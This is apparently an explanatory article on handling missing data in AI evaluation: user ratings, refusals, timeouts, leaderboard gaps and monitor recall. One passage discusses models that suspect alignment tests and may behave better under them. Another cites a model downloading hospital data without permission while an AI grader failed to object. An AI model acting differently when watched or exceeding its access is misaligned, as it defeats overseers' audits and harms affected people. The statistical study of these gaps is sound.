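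After developers fix a problem, the team can rerun the old prompts. If a prompt fails every time in 300 independent tries, its success probability is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to prompts the team never tried, and a determined attacker would probably move on to those.

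## Can user feedback and usage logs show how well a deployed model performs?

Unlike red-team prompts, user ratings and usage logs come directly from ordinary use. But users affect what these data include when they choose which model to use, whether to rate an answer, when to leave, and whether to let the company store the conversation. Each of these choices can depend on how well the model performs.

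Users rate very few answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for programmers, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of 36,000 answers (0.6%), and only 2% of conversations contained a rating. A thumbs-up also doesn't prove that an answer was good for the user. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. An operator who recovered every missing rating would therefore learn how many users approve of the answers, but not how many benefit from them.

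Users who leave early can make a chatbot look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 users each have two questions. Half have easy questions, which the chatbot answers well 90% of the time, and half have hard ones, which it answers well 50% of the time, so 70% of first answers are good. If everyone who gets a bad first answer leaves, 450 users with easy questions and 250 with hard ones remain, and about 76% of second answers are good. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) studies this kind of dropout, in which a person's record stops and never resumes.

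The bias can also go the other way. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that in two public collections of chatbot conversations, users often gave negative feedback in later messages and rarely gave positive feedback. Perhaps many satisfied users left once they had what they wanted. Treating silence as a mild complaint is also risky. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) warns that penalising a system for missing scores can move the estimate away from what it would be if no scores were missing.

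Storage rules affect which conversations researchers can compare over time. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, and Sharma and colleagues used rated conversations to look back over a year. Potentially distorting conversations became more common in this sample, particularly after May 2025, but the researchers caution that the mix of users who give feedback may have changed.

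### Lessons from recommender systems

Companies that recommend films and products faced these problems before chatbot operators did, because people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) compared recommending a film to giving a patient a drug, and used inverse probability weighting to evaluate recommender systems.

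One experiment started with a complete table of film ratings and revealed 5% of it. Ratings of four or five stars were the most likely to be revealed, and each star below four cut that chance by three quarters. The experiment compared two sets of predictions. The first wrongly predicted five stars for some films that deserved one, and the second did so for some films that deserved four. Across the full table, the average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. On the revealed ratings alone, the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked better. Weighting the revealed ratings recovered the true errors almost exactly.

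These weights depended on the ratings themselves, and Schnabel and colleagues knew them only because they had written the rule. For real data they used Bayes' rule:

P(R = 1 | Y = y) = P(Y = y | R = 1) · P(R = 1) / P(Y = y).

The denominator is the share of *all* items that would get rating y, which Schnabel and colleagues estimated from a small random sample. In a Yahoo music dataset, 15,400 users gave over 300,000 ratings to songs they chose themselves, and 5,400 of them also rated ten random songs each. Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of the random ratings to estimate the weights. Training a prediction model with these weights cut its mean squared error on the remaining random ratings from 1.89 to 0.99. In a simulated coat shop, where they estimated the weights only from recorded features such as age and coat type, the error fell from 1.20 to 1.09. The two datasets differ in other ways,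 but the comparison suggests how much a few random ratings can help.

However, this method is circular for an operator who wants only the average quality. Weighting the self-selected ratings by these probabilities gives exactly the average of the random sample, so the other 300,000 ratings add nothing. They are useful for more detailed questions, such as quality by topic, if the share of satisfied users who leave a rating is the same in every topic, and so is the share of dissatisfied users who do.

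Later work on recommender systems often used doubly robust estimates. *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random* (2024) calculates their bias over a fixed list of user–item pairs. In *Unveiling Extraneous Sampling Bias with Data Missing-Not-At-Random* (2025), Zheng, Yang and colleagues point out that the pairs a company cares about may not be on that list. They show that the estimate is then biased even if all the weights and predictions are correct, and propose a version that treats the list as a sample from a larger population.

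A chatbot's log has the same limitation, since it covers last month's conversations and the operator usually cares about next month's. The new method still assumes that features and ratings have the same joint distribution in both sets, so it would not correct for a product launch that attracts a different kind of user.

### A simulation with 20,000 interactions

Morandi and Viswanathan adapted these ideas to chatbots. They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four model answers to each prompt, and counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. By this measure, the true quality was 62.5%. Software grouped the prompts into 18 topics. In each topic, simulated satisfied users left a rating with a probability drawn from between 2% and 12%, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to leave one.

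They compared two simple methods with five Bayesian models. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a probability distribution chosen for each unknown quantity before the analyst sees the data.

| Method | Assumption about who rates | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Everyone is equally likely to | 26% | – |
| Inverse probability weighting | Only the topic matters | 38% | – |
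| Basic | Only the topic matters | 36% | 33–40% |
| Enhanced | Satisfaction matters, equally in every topic | 85% | 83–86% |
| Corrected-Global | Only satisfaction matters, and topics are ignored | 37% | 19–59% |
| Hierarchical-Sentiment | Satisfaction matters, differently by topic | 30% | 14–53% |
| Hierarchical-Informed | The same, with informative priors | 55% | 38–72% |

As with the 360 ratings, each topic gives two counts for three unknowns: its quality and the two groups' rating rates. Every model therefore needs an extra assumption. The basic model assumes that the two rates are equal. The enhanced model assumes that each group's rate is the same across all 18 topics, which leaves 20 unknowns and 36 counts. That is enough to produce a single estimate, but the rates differed between topics, so the estimate was 22 points too high, with an interval only three points wide.

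The informed model uses two priors, that satisfied users leave a rating around 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are around 2.5 times as likely to leave one. It fitted the simulated ratings about as well as the basic model did, although their estimates of quality were 18 points apart. When Morandi and Viswanathan redrew the rating behaviour 50 times, the informed model's intervals contained the true quality every time, while the basic model's never did.

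### Where the 55% comes from

We can approximate the informed model's estimate without fitting the model. In the simulation, 16.7% of interactions got a rating and 26% of those ratings were positive, so 4.4% of interactions got a thumbs-up. If satisfied users click thumbs-up 7% of the time, then users were satisfied in 4.4 / 7, or 62%, of interactions. The second prior, that dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to leave a rating, gives a lower figure. The odds of good to bad among the ratings are 0.35, and multiplying by 2.5 gives 0.89, or 47% satisfied. The model's estimate of 55% lies between the two.

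The 7% is also the midpoint of the simulator's range of 2% to 12%, and Morandi and Viswanathan describe it as calibrated for the simulator. A real operator wouldn't know what value to use. The first calculation would give 87% if the operator used 5%, and 44% if they used 10%.

They advise setting the priors from the company's dashboard. But a dashboard shows the share of *all* conversations that get a thumbs-up, not the share of satisfied users who click, so they convert one into the other by assuming that about half of users are satisfied. In their worked example, 5% of conversations get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, so the priors become 10% for satisfied users' rating rate and 2 for the ratio of dissatisfied users' rating rate to that of satisfied users. Multiplying the observed odds of 0.5 (5 / 10) by 2 gives odds of 1, or 50% satisfied, which is what they assumed at the start. Any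 other dashboard would lead to the same result, including that of the chatbot with 360 ratings and a true quality of 80%.

Morandi and Viswanathan argue that this is not circular because their priors are wide enough to allow for any true quality between 30% and 70%. They consider that range wider than is reasonable for a commercial product, yet the deployment they cite had a corrected quality of 83%. They also recommend keeping the same priors for later versions. The method could then detect improvements if users' rating habits stay the same, but the estimated level of quality would still depend on the initial priors.

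The intervals contained the true quality in all 50 runs, but this is limited evidence that the method works. The intervals were typically 40 points wide, and every run used the same interactions, with the same true quality of 62.5%. A fixed interval of 40% to 80%, chosen without looking at the data, would also have contained the true quality in every run.

Varying the strength of the selection is more informative:

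| Dissatisfied users rate up to | Error of plain average | Error of weighting | Error of informed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time as often | 2.5 points | 0.2 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 times as often | 18.0 points | 11.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 times as often | 36.3 points | 24.6 points | 7.7 points |
| 30 times as often | 43.0 points | 31.2 points | 12.9 points |

The priors are useful if they describe users roughly correctly, and harmful if satisfaction doesn't affect who rates.

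The simulation was also easier than a real deployment. Morandi and Viswanathan discarded 9,768 of the 20,000 interactions because their software couldn't assign them to a topic. A real operator couldn't assume that the remaining interactions represent the discarded ones, because a chatbot may well handle unusual requests worst. The 16.7% rating rate is also far above the 0.5% to 5% they cite for production systems. It gave them about 95 ratings per topic, and a 2% rate would have given about 11.

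A fair test would use real deployments of very different quality and keep every conversation. The testers would set the priors in advance, using data from another product, and then ask a random sample of users, including those who never rate, whether they were satisfied. This survey could also estimate satisfaction without the model, and would need answers from only about 23 random users to give an interval as narrow as the informed model's.

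Such a test should take its ground truth from users, because a judge model can miss what bothered them. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise answers with and without the user's feedback. They selected the real conversations where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem. A judge model preferred that revision in only 34% of cases when a large model wrote the revisions, and in 54% when a small model did. These figures are rough because the researchers used another model prompt to label which revisions had fixed the problem, and those labels agreed only weakly with human annotations.

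### When users choose their model

Logs can mislead even if every user leaves a rating. Suppose half of an assistant's users like short answers and half like long ones, and 80% of each group picks the model that suits them:

| Share satisfied | Users who like short answers | Users who like long answers | Everyone, if all used it | Those who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (brief) | 90% | 40% | 65% | 80% |
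| Model B (thorough) | 60% | 80% | 70% | 76% |

Model B would satisfy more people if everyone used it, but model A looks better in the log. Weighting by users' preferences would correct this, but the log doesn't record those preferences.

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that their small randomised experiment and replay, which reruns each model on stored prompts, together identify the value of every model in the experiment:

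value of model a = E_X [ E_{M ~ replay(X, a)} [ s(X, M) ] ].

Here X is the prompt and everything else the model received, M is its answer, and s(X, M) is the average score in the experiment for that answer to that prompt.

The proof uses two facts: random assignment makes the choice of model unrelated to users' preferences, and the answer depends only on the prompt and the model. So among users with the same prompt, those who receive a particular answer have the same mix of preferences as the rest, and s is the average opinion of all users with that prompt, not just those who favour a particular model. Replay shows how often each model would give each answer. Averaging s over the answers, weighted by these frequencies, and then over the prompts gives the model's value.

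The log doesn't appear in the formula, so bias in the log can't affect identification. An evaluator may still use the log to reduce estimation error, for example when predicting s for answers that nobody in the experiment scored.

Replay isn't needed for identification either. A model's average score in the experiment comes from a random set of users, so it is an unbiased estimate of the model's value. But with 200 scores for 20 models, each model has only ten, and the standard error of its satisfaction rate could be as high as 16 percentage points. Replay improves precision by using scores for one model's answers to help estimate the value of other models that answer similarly. This should also work for a model outside the experiment if its answers resemble ones that users have already scored, although the theorem doesn't cover this case.

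The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The experiment assigns models at random.
- Replay gives each answer with the same probability as the deployed model, and gives no answers that the experiment couldn't have produced.
- A user would give the same answer the same score in the experiment as in ordinary use.
- Once the prompt and model are fixed, nothing else about the user affects the answer.
- The prompts in the experiment represent the target population.

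The third assumption could fail if people are kinder to a model they chose than to one they were assigned. The fourth fails in conversations with several turns. A patient user may explain what was wrong with the first answer and then get a good one, while an impatient user with the same opening prompt may swear or leave. The transcript then depends on the user's patience as well as on the prompt and model. The experiment's plain averages would still be valid, because random assignment doesn't depend on how long a conversation lasts.

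The theorem also assumes that every user in the experiment provides a score. If the scores come from a thumbs-up button that 2% of users click, random assignment removes the bias from users choosing which model to use, but not the bias from users choosing whether to rate it.

### How much the logs helped

Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of combining logged and experimental scores. They built both sets of data by sampling from stored or generated answers, without involving real users. In the main test, 20 systems summarised 48 news articles and a judge model scored the summaries. The table shows regret on a scale from 0 to 1. Regret is the average loss from using the system an estimator recommends for an article instead of the best one.

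| Logged scores | Experimental scores | Regret, experiment only | Regret, best method using the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log seems to help when the experiment has only 20 scores but not when it has 200, though these differences are small compared with the noise. The experiment-only method ignores the log, so its regret should not depend on the log's size, yet with 20 experimental scores it was 0.0170 in one row and 0.0140 in another. Using the log alone, with no correction, gave a regret of 0.0123 to 0.0128. The simulated self-selection evidently did little harm, so the test can't show how well the methods correct for self-selection that does more.

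The results were different for estimating each system's average score. With 20,000 logged scores and between 100 and 800 experimental ones, the typical error was 8.4 points using the experiment alone and 4.8 using the log alone. It was 2.0 points for a method that used the log to learn a compact description of the answers but took the scores from the experiment. This method was also the worst of the six at recommending a system for each article. Operators may therefore need one method to measure a model's overall performance and another to route each request to the best model.

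The best method also depended on what the score measured. In a second test, the answers were attempts to fix software bugs, and the score combined whether a fix worked with features such as its size and focus. Using the compact description worked best when features like size and focus dominated the score. Once whether the fix worked counted for more than about a quarter of the score, methods that used the logged scores directly did better, because the description contained little information about whether a fix worked. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised evaluation.

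## How should refusals, timeouts and unreported scores be counted?

When an evaluator gives every model the same questions, users' choices no longer affect the results, but the table of scores can still have empty cells. A model may decline a question or run out of time, and a developer may never publish a score. The evaluator can drop the empty cells, score them as wrong, or fill them with estimates (imputation).

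Suppose two models take a test of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Model A answers 90 questions and gets 72 right. Model B answers 60 and gets 54 right.

| Rule for unanswered questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 80% | 90% |
| Score them as wrong | 72% | 54% |
| Impute random guesses (25% right) | 74.5% | 64% |
| Worst-case bounds if forced to answer | 72% to 82% | 54% to 94% |

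B is more accurate on the questions it answers, but A gets more questions right overall. A stays ahead if unanswered questions are scored as random guesses. Assuming both models would get the same share of their unanswered questions right, that share would have to be above 60% for B to overtake A. The worst-case bounds overlap, so we can't tell from the data which model would do better if both had to answer every question.

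The choice also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns one point, no answer earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *c* points. Model A scores 72 − 18*c* and model B scores 54 − 6*c*, so B scores higher if *c* is above 1.5. The right penalty might be far higher than that in medicine and far lower in a trivia quiz.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains a similar reversal. The researchers gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. Each question had two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with another wrong answer in its place. Each model answered both versions three times, giving 9,312 responses. The table covers four of the models on the version with a right answer. The last two columns are approximations calculated from the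 published rates.

| Model | Abstained | Right, of those answered | Right, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63% | 92% | 34% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36% | 69% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6% | 59% | 56% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 58% | 58% |

Dropping abstentions puts Astra first among these four, and scoring them as wrong puts it last. With the points scheme above, Astra beats Sol if *c* is more than about 0.6.

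Astra's high accuracy when it did answer suggests that it abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. But frequent abstention doesn't prove that a model notices when no option is right. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear for only two models, Astra and Fable 5.1. No Arctic expert reviewed the questions, so some abstentions may be sensible responses to faulty questions.

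### Does a missing answer exist?

If the estimand is how often a user gets a right answer, the evaluator should score a refusal as wrong rather than treat it as missing data, because the user didn't get a right answer. If the estimand is how often the model would be right when forced to answer, a refusal leaves the outcome missing, but the evaluator may be able to obtain it by asking again.

In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,579 questions with images from Japanese medical licensing exams, then repeated them without the images. The drop in accuracy measures how much the images help. Without the images, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini declined many questions, typically explaining that the figure was missing. When Xun and colleagues asked again and allowed guessing, the models got about 25% right, slightly above the 20% expected by chance.

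| | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined without images | 11.2% | 20.3% |
| Image effect, refusals scored as wrong | 22.9 points | 23.1 points |
| Image effect, refusals dropped | 17.0 points | 12.2 points |
| Image effect, forced guesses imputed | 20.1 points | 18.1 points |

JMed48k counts refusals, timeouts, errors and unreadable answers as wrong in its main results. Xun and colleagues call this rule conservative because it stops a model from raising its accuracy by abstaining. However, the rule isn't conservative for the image effect, which is accuracy with images minus accuracy without them. The refusals occurred when the images were absent, so counting them as wrong lowers only the accuracy without images and gives the largest estimate of the effect.

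Dropping the refusals makes the effect of the images look too small, because it removes the questions where they mattered most. The figures for GPT-5 mini imply that it got about 66% of the declined questions right when it could see the images. The images helped by about 41 points on those questions, compared with 12 points on the rest. For a model that has to answer, the forced guesses give the most credible estimate.

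Sometimes the refusal itself is the harm. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examined bias tests that discard refusals before scoring. Each of its two datasets contained 360 responses from three small open models to prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health histories. Prompts in the first asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting someone a room, and prompts in the second asked what action to take.

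All 154 confirmed refusals came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the first dataset, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. In the second, it refused 58 and 33 respectively, a ratio of 1.76. A small error in the filter could hide this difference. A version that missed curly apostrophes in words such as "can't" would have reduced the second ratio to 1.15.

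Kashif and colleagues then added the refusals back and scored them with two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four LLM judges. None of these tools detected the difference in refusal rates. Two of the judges flagged most responses of any kind. The other two rated most refusals as unbiased, so including refusals made the group that was refused more often look less badly treated. With Llama as the judge, the ratio of biased responses about North Koreans to those about Americans fell from 2.38 to 2.03 in the first dataset. One word list showed a larger gap, but only because it contained "can", which matched "can't".

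A better judge wouldn't solve this problem, because each tool scores one response at a time and the disparity appears only in comparisons between groups. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in completed answers. Only one small model refused, so the ratios are weak evidence about other models, but the argument for reporting refusals separately doesn't depend on how large the ratios are.

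### Comparing models where both answered

Model B's lead of 90% to 80% on answered questions compares different sets of questions. Principal strata, which the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced in 2002, can separate this difference from a difference in accuracy. They group cases by what would happen under each alternative. In the example with 100 questions, the groups might look like this:

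| Who answers | Questions | A right | B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 55 | 54 |
| Only A | 30 | 17 | – |
| Only B | 0 | – | – |
| Neither | 10 | – | – |

On the 60 questions that both models answered, A scored 92% and B scored 90%. B had the higher score when each model was graded only on the questions it answered, because B declined harder ones, on which A scored 57%.

In a medical trial, each patient usually gets only one treatment, so researchers can't tell who would have completed the trial on either treatment. But an evaluator can give both models the same question and see whether each one answers. The evaluator can then compare their answers on the questions both answered, without assuming anything about the filter.

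However, the result applies only to those questions, and a model that skips questions may have an advantage because of which ones it skips. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and which questions one can answer is unrelated to which the other can. One model attempts every question, while the other attempts only those it can answer correctly. On the 60 questions both attempt, the selective model scores 100% and the other scores about 60%, ignoring lucky guesses, although each can answer 60 of the full 100.

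A model may also answer a question on some runs and decline it on others. If it tends to decline on runs where it would have been wrong, its completed answers overstate its accuracy, even on shared questions.

### When each model has different users

An A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to one of two models, is more like a medical trial. Suppose the company assigns 1,000 users to each model. Model A gets 90 ratings, 72 of them good, and model B gets 60 ratings, 54 of them good. Nobody knows which of A's raters would also have rated B.

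Lee bounds can help here. The economist David Lee published them in 2009 to study how job training affects wages, where the data have the same gaps as in Heckman's work. They require random assignment and an assumption called monotonicity, which here means that anyone who would rate B would also rate A, though some users might rate only A.

Under this assumption, 6% of users would rate either model. They include all 60 of B's raters and, apart from sampling error, 60 of A's 90. We don't know which 60, but we can consider the extremes:

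- If the other 30 raters all gave good ratings, 42 of the 60 ratings were good, or 70%.
- If the other 30 include all 18 who gave bad ratings, all 60 ratings were good, or 100%.

B's figure for the same kind of user is 90%, so among people who would rate either model, A is between 20 points worse and 10 points better. The range is wide because different people used each model. In the version with shared questions, the evaluator could observe the 2-point difference directly.

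Monotonicity is doubtful for thumbs-up buttons. A user who clicks only when annoyed might rate a bad answer from B but ignore a good one from A. The assumption is more plausible if A is simply faster, so that fewer users leave before the rating buttons appear. Without it, the two groups of raters might not overlap, and the comparison might apply to nobody. Even when the assumption holds, the bounds apply only to users who would rate both models.

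### Runs in which the model suspects a test

Evaluators also create missing data when they discard runs. To audit a model before release, they may give it opportunities to misbehave and record what it does. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report by the UK AI Security Institute, says that AI safety increasingly depends on such audits, among other things. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, so an evaluator might want to discard any run in which the model voices that suspicion.

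Discarding runs in which the model suspects a test may leave very little data. In December 2026, the institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, so only 40 of every 1,000 runs would remain. If none of the 40 showed misbehaviour, the true rate in similar runs could still be as high as about 7% from sampling error alone. For all 1,000 scenarios, the worst-case bounds on how often the model would misbehave if it suspected nothing would be 0% and 96%.

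To narrow this range, the evaluator has to assume something about how the model would have behaved in the other 960 scenarios if it had not suspected a test. The simplest assumption is that it would have behaved as it did in the remaining 40, but this is doubtful because obvious opportunities to misbehave may be what make a scenario look like a test, and the remaining 40 may have fewer of them. The model might also suspect a test without mentioning it, in which case even those 40 runs don't show how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

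Keeping all 1,000 runs gives a valid estimate of behaviour under test conditions, but doesn't show how the model would behave in use. An evaluator can report separate results for runs where the model said it suspected a test and runs where it didn't, with the number of runs in each group. If the same scenario sometimes raises suspicion and sometimes doesn't, comparing runs of that scenario removes differences between scenarios. But whatever made the model suspicious on one run may also have affected its behaviour in other ways.

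### Timeouts and item response theory

Timeouts are most common when models spend a long time reasoning. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested models at several reasoning levels on 820 problems, usually with five attempts per problem. The share of attempts that returned nothing usable ranged from 0% to about 13% across 53 configurations. GPT-5.4's average score fell from 0.620 at the "High" level to 0.616 at "X-High", where 2.3% of attempts failed. Counting those failures as zero could make more reasoning look harmful when it isn't.

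Patel and colleagues treat failed attempts as missing and use item response theory, which estimates each model's ability together with each problem's difficulty. In its common two-parameter form, the chance of a right answer is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty and a is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. GIM allows partial credit, so Patel and colleagues convert each score p, after a small adjustment for scores of exactly 0 or 1, into log-odds, y = ln(p / (1 − p)). Leaving out their adjustment for lenient judges, the estimated ability is

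θ = Σ a(y + ab) / Σ a².

The sums include only scored problems, so empty cells have no effect. By this measure, GPT-5.4's ability rises from 1.21 at High to 1.23 at X-High. But the 95% intervals typically extend about 0.05 either side, so neither method shows a clear difference between the two levels.

Ignoring failures assumes that, on the same problem, failed attempts would have scored as well as completed ones. Patel and colleagues found that models use far more text on harder problems, so timeouts probably occur mostly on those. Item response theory can adjust for this because it estimates how hard each problem is. But a model may also run longer on an attempt because it is stuck. Its failed attempts would then have scored worse than its completed ones on the same problem, and leaving them out would overstate its ability.

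If a server error interrupts an attempt, the evaluator should rerun it, as Patel and colleagues did in a second pass. A late answer counts as a failure if real users face the same time limit, as with time limits for agents.

### Gaps in leaderboards

Leaderboards often have far more empty cells than a single benchmark does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a method similar to item response theory to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. With only 1,324 scores, about four-fifths of the cells were empty. Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

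The method works well when the gaps are due to difficulty. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of −1 and a hard one has a difficulty of 1, with a set to 1 for both:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (ability 0) | 73% | 27% |
| Stronger model (ability 1) | 88% | 50% |

If the weaker model has only the easy score and the stronger one only the hard score, their averages are 73% and 50%, which ranks the weaker model higher. The formula above gives the correct abilities, 0 and 1, but it needs scores from other models tested on both benchmarks to estimate how much harder one is than the other.

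Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, tested this with simulated score tables. In one, a weak cybersecurity product faced only easy attacks, a strong one faced mostly hard attacks, and one-third of the cells were empty. The ranking by simple averages correlated at 0.81 with the true ranking, while item response theory recovered the true order exactly. Kang generated the scores from the same kind of model that item response theory fits, so real tables are likely to be harder to rank correctly.

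Kang also warns that data missing not at random (MNAR), as when developers withhold poor scores, can still bias the results. Suppose a model would score 60% on half of a set of benchmarks and 40% on the other half, and every benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and *a* = 1. Using every score gives an estimated ability of 0. If the developer publishes only the better half, the estimate rises to ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. Adjusting for difficulty can't correct this because the benchmarks are all equally difficult. Which scores are missing depends on the model's strengths and weaknesses, which a single ability number leaves out.

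If many developers withhold poor scores, the benchmarks look easier than they are, and a developer who publishes everything looks worse by comparison. The published scores can't reliably show how much has been withheld, as Howe found with Papers with Code. Ho and colleagues combine results from Epoch AI's own tests with scores from outside sources. A developer can't withhold a poor result from Epoch AI's tests, but may be able to keep one out of the outside data.

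## How many failures does a monitor miss when only flagged transcripts are reviewed?

When reviewers read only the transcripts that a monitor flags, they don't learn how many failures are in the rest. They can calculate the monitor's precision (the share of flagged transcripts that contain a real failure), but not its recall (the share of all failures that it flags), because recall depends on how many failures it missed.

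Medical researchers call this problem partial verification bias. Everyone gets a cheap screening test, but the definitive test may be a biopsy, so doctors mostly reserve it for patients who test positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a made-up example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The other 400 have normal scans, but 40 of them also have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. The scan detected 50 of the 55 cancers found by biopsy, so its recall (doctors say "sensitivity") appears to be 91%.

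### The Begg and Greenes correction

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It has three steps:

1. Take the share of examined positive patients who have the disease, and apply it to all positive patients. Here, 50 of 75 is 67%, so the 100 abnormal scans include about 67 cancers.
2. Do the same for negative patients. Here, 5 of 40 is 12.5%, so the 400 normal scans include about 50 cancers.
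3. Divide the first number by the sum of the two. The corrected recall is 67 / 117, or 57%.

If n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative patients, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares with the disease among those examined, then

recall = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀).

This is inverse probability weighting with the test result as the only recorded feature. It assumes that diagnoses are missing at random (MAR), meaning that among patients with the same test result, whether a patient is examined is unrelated to whether they are ill. If doctors also consider age when deciding whom to examine, the analyst can apply the correction within each age group. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to three screening tests at once, which would suit a company that runs several monitors.

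### An audit of 500 transcripts

Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts. Reviewers read all 1,000 and confirm 400 failures. They also read 500 randomly chosen transcripts from the 99,000 unflagged ones and find one failure. Among the transcripts they read, the monitor caught 400 of 401 failures, or 99.8%. But one failure in 500 suggests about 198 failures among all 99,000 unflagged transcripts, so the corrected recall is 400 / 598, or 67%.

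That estimate depends heavily on a single transcript:

| Failures found in the audit | Estimated failures missed | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 36% to 100% |
| 1 | 198 | 67% | 27% to 99% |
| 2 | 396 | 50% | 22% to 89% |
| 3 | 594 | 40% | 19% to 77% |

If the monitor missed 198 failures, an audit of this size would have a 37% chance of finding none of them. The company might then believe its monitor catches every failure.

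The precision of the recall estimate depends mainly on how many missed failures the audit finds, and only indirectly on how many transcripts reviewers read. An audit of 5,000 transcripts that found ten failures would give the same estimate of 67%, but with an interval of about 52% to 81%. To show with the same confidence that recall is at least 90%, reviewers would have to read nearly 8,000 unflagged transcripts and find no failures.

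Medical studies have the same difficulty. In an example from Cronin and Vickers, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected recall from 77% to 87%. They also re-examined a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%, which one missed case would have reduced to 70%.

Their simulations show that it also matters which patients doctors examine. They estimated a related measure, the chance that a test scores a patient with the disease above one without it. When doctors examined 60% of patients but almost nobody in the lowest-scoring 30%, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. When doctors examined just 10% of patients, spread fairly evenly across the scores, the intervals contained it 93% of the time. By analogy, reading many more transcripts just below the monitor's threshold would not make up for ignoring those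 with low scores.

The correction also assumes that reviewers judge every transcript correctly. If they overlook the same share of failures in flagged and unflagged transcripts, the recall estimate stays the same, but false alarms can lower it. If reviewers wrongly see a failure in 0.2% of harmless transcripts, they will add about 198 imaginary misses to the 198 real ones, and the estimated recall will fall to about 50%. Reviewers may also read less carefully when they know the monitor didn't flag a transcript, which would make recall look too high. Automated reviewers make mistakes too. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case where an AI grader did not consistently object when another model downloaded 24 years of hospital data without permission.

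### When reviewers choose what looks suspicious

Reviewers with time for only 500 unflagged transcripts may prefer to read the most suspicious ones. Suppose they do, and find ten failures. The standard correction assumes the 500 are typical, so it would give an estimate of 1,980 missed failures and a recall of 17%, which is too low. Counting only the failures found in review would give 400 / 410, or 98%, which is too high.

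The data are now missing not at random (MNAR), unless the log records everything that made a transcript look suspicious. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe several methods for this situation. One is Zhou's extension of the Begg and Greenes correction, which uses a sensitivity parameter *k*. Here, *k* is how many times as likely reviewers are to pick an unflagged transcript with a failure as one without. Dividing the odds of failure among the chosen transcripts, 10 to 490, by *k* gives the odds among all unflagged transcripts:

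| *k* | Estimated failures missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,980 | 17% |
| 5 | 402 | 50% |
| 10 | 202 | 66% |
| 20 | 101 | 80% |

The reviewers could give a range for *k*, or a prior, as in the Bayesian versions of the method. Without any assumption about *k*, recall could be anywhere from 0.4% to 98%.

Another method, by Kosinski and Barnhart, tries to estimate the filter's effect by fitting three regressions together, for who has the disease, what the test result is and who gets examined. Arifin and Yusof apply it to 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, of whom only 471 had the definitive examination. The scan's recall is 97.5% with no correction, 81.9% with the Begg and Greenes correction and 71.2% with the three regressions. The last figure isn't necessarily the best, because without further patient characteristics this version estimates six unknowns from only five independent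 counts, so many other values would fit equally well. It also implies that the odds of being examined were about 0.3 times as high for patients with heart disease as for healthy patients with the same scan result, which would be odd if doctors were sending the patients they thought most ill. The worst-case bounds, which assume nothing about how patients were chosen for examination, run from 14% to almost 100%.

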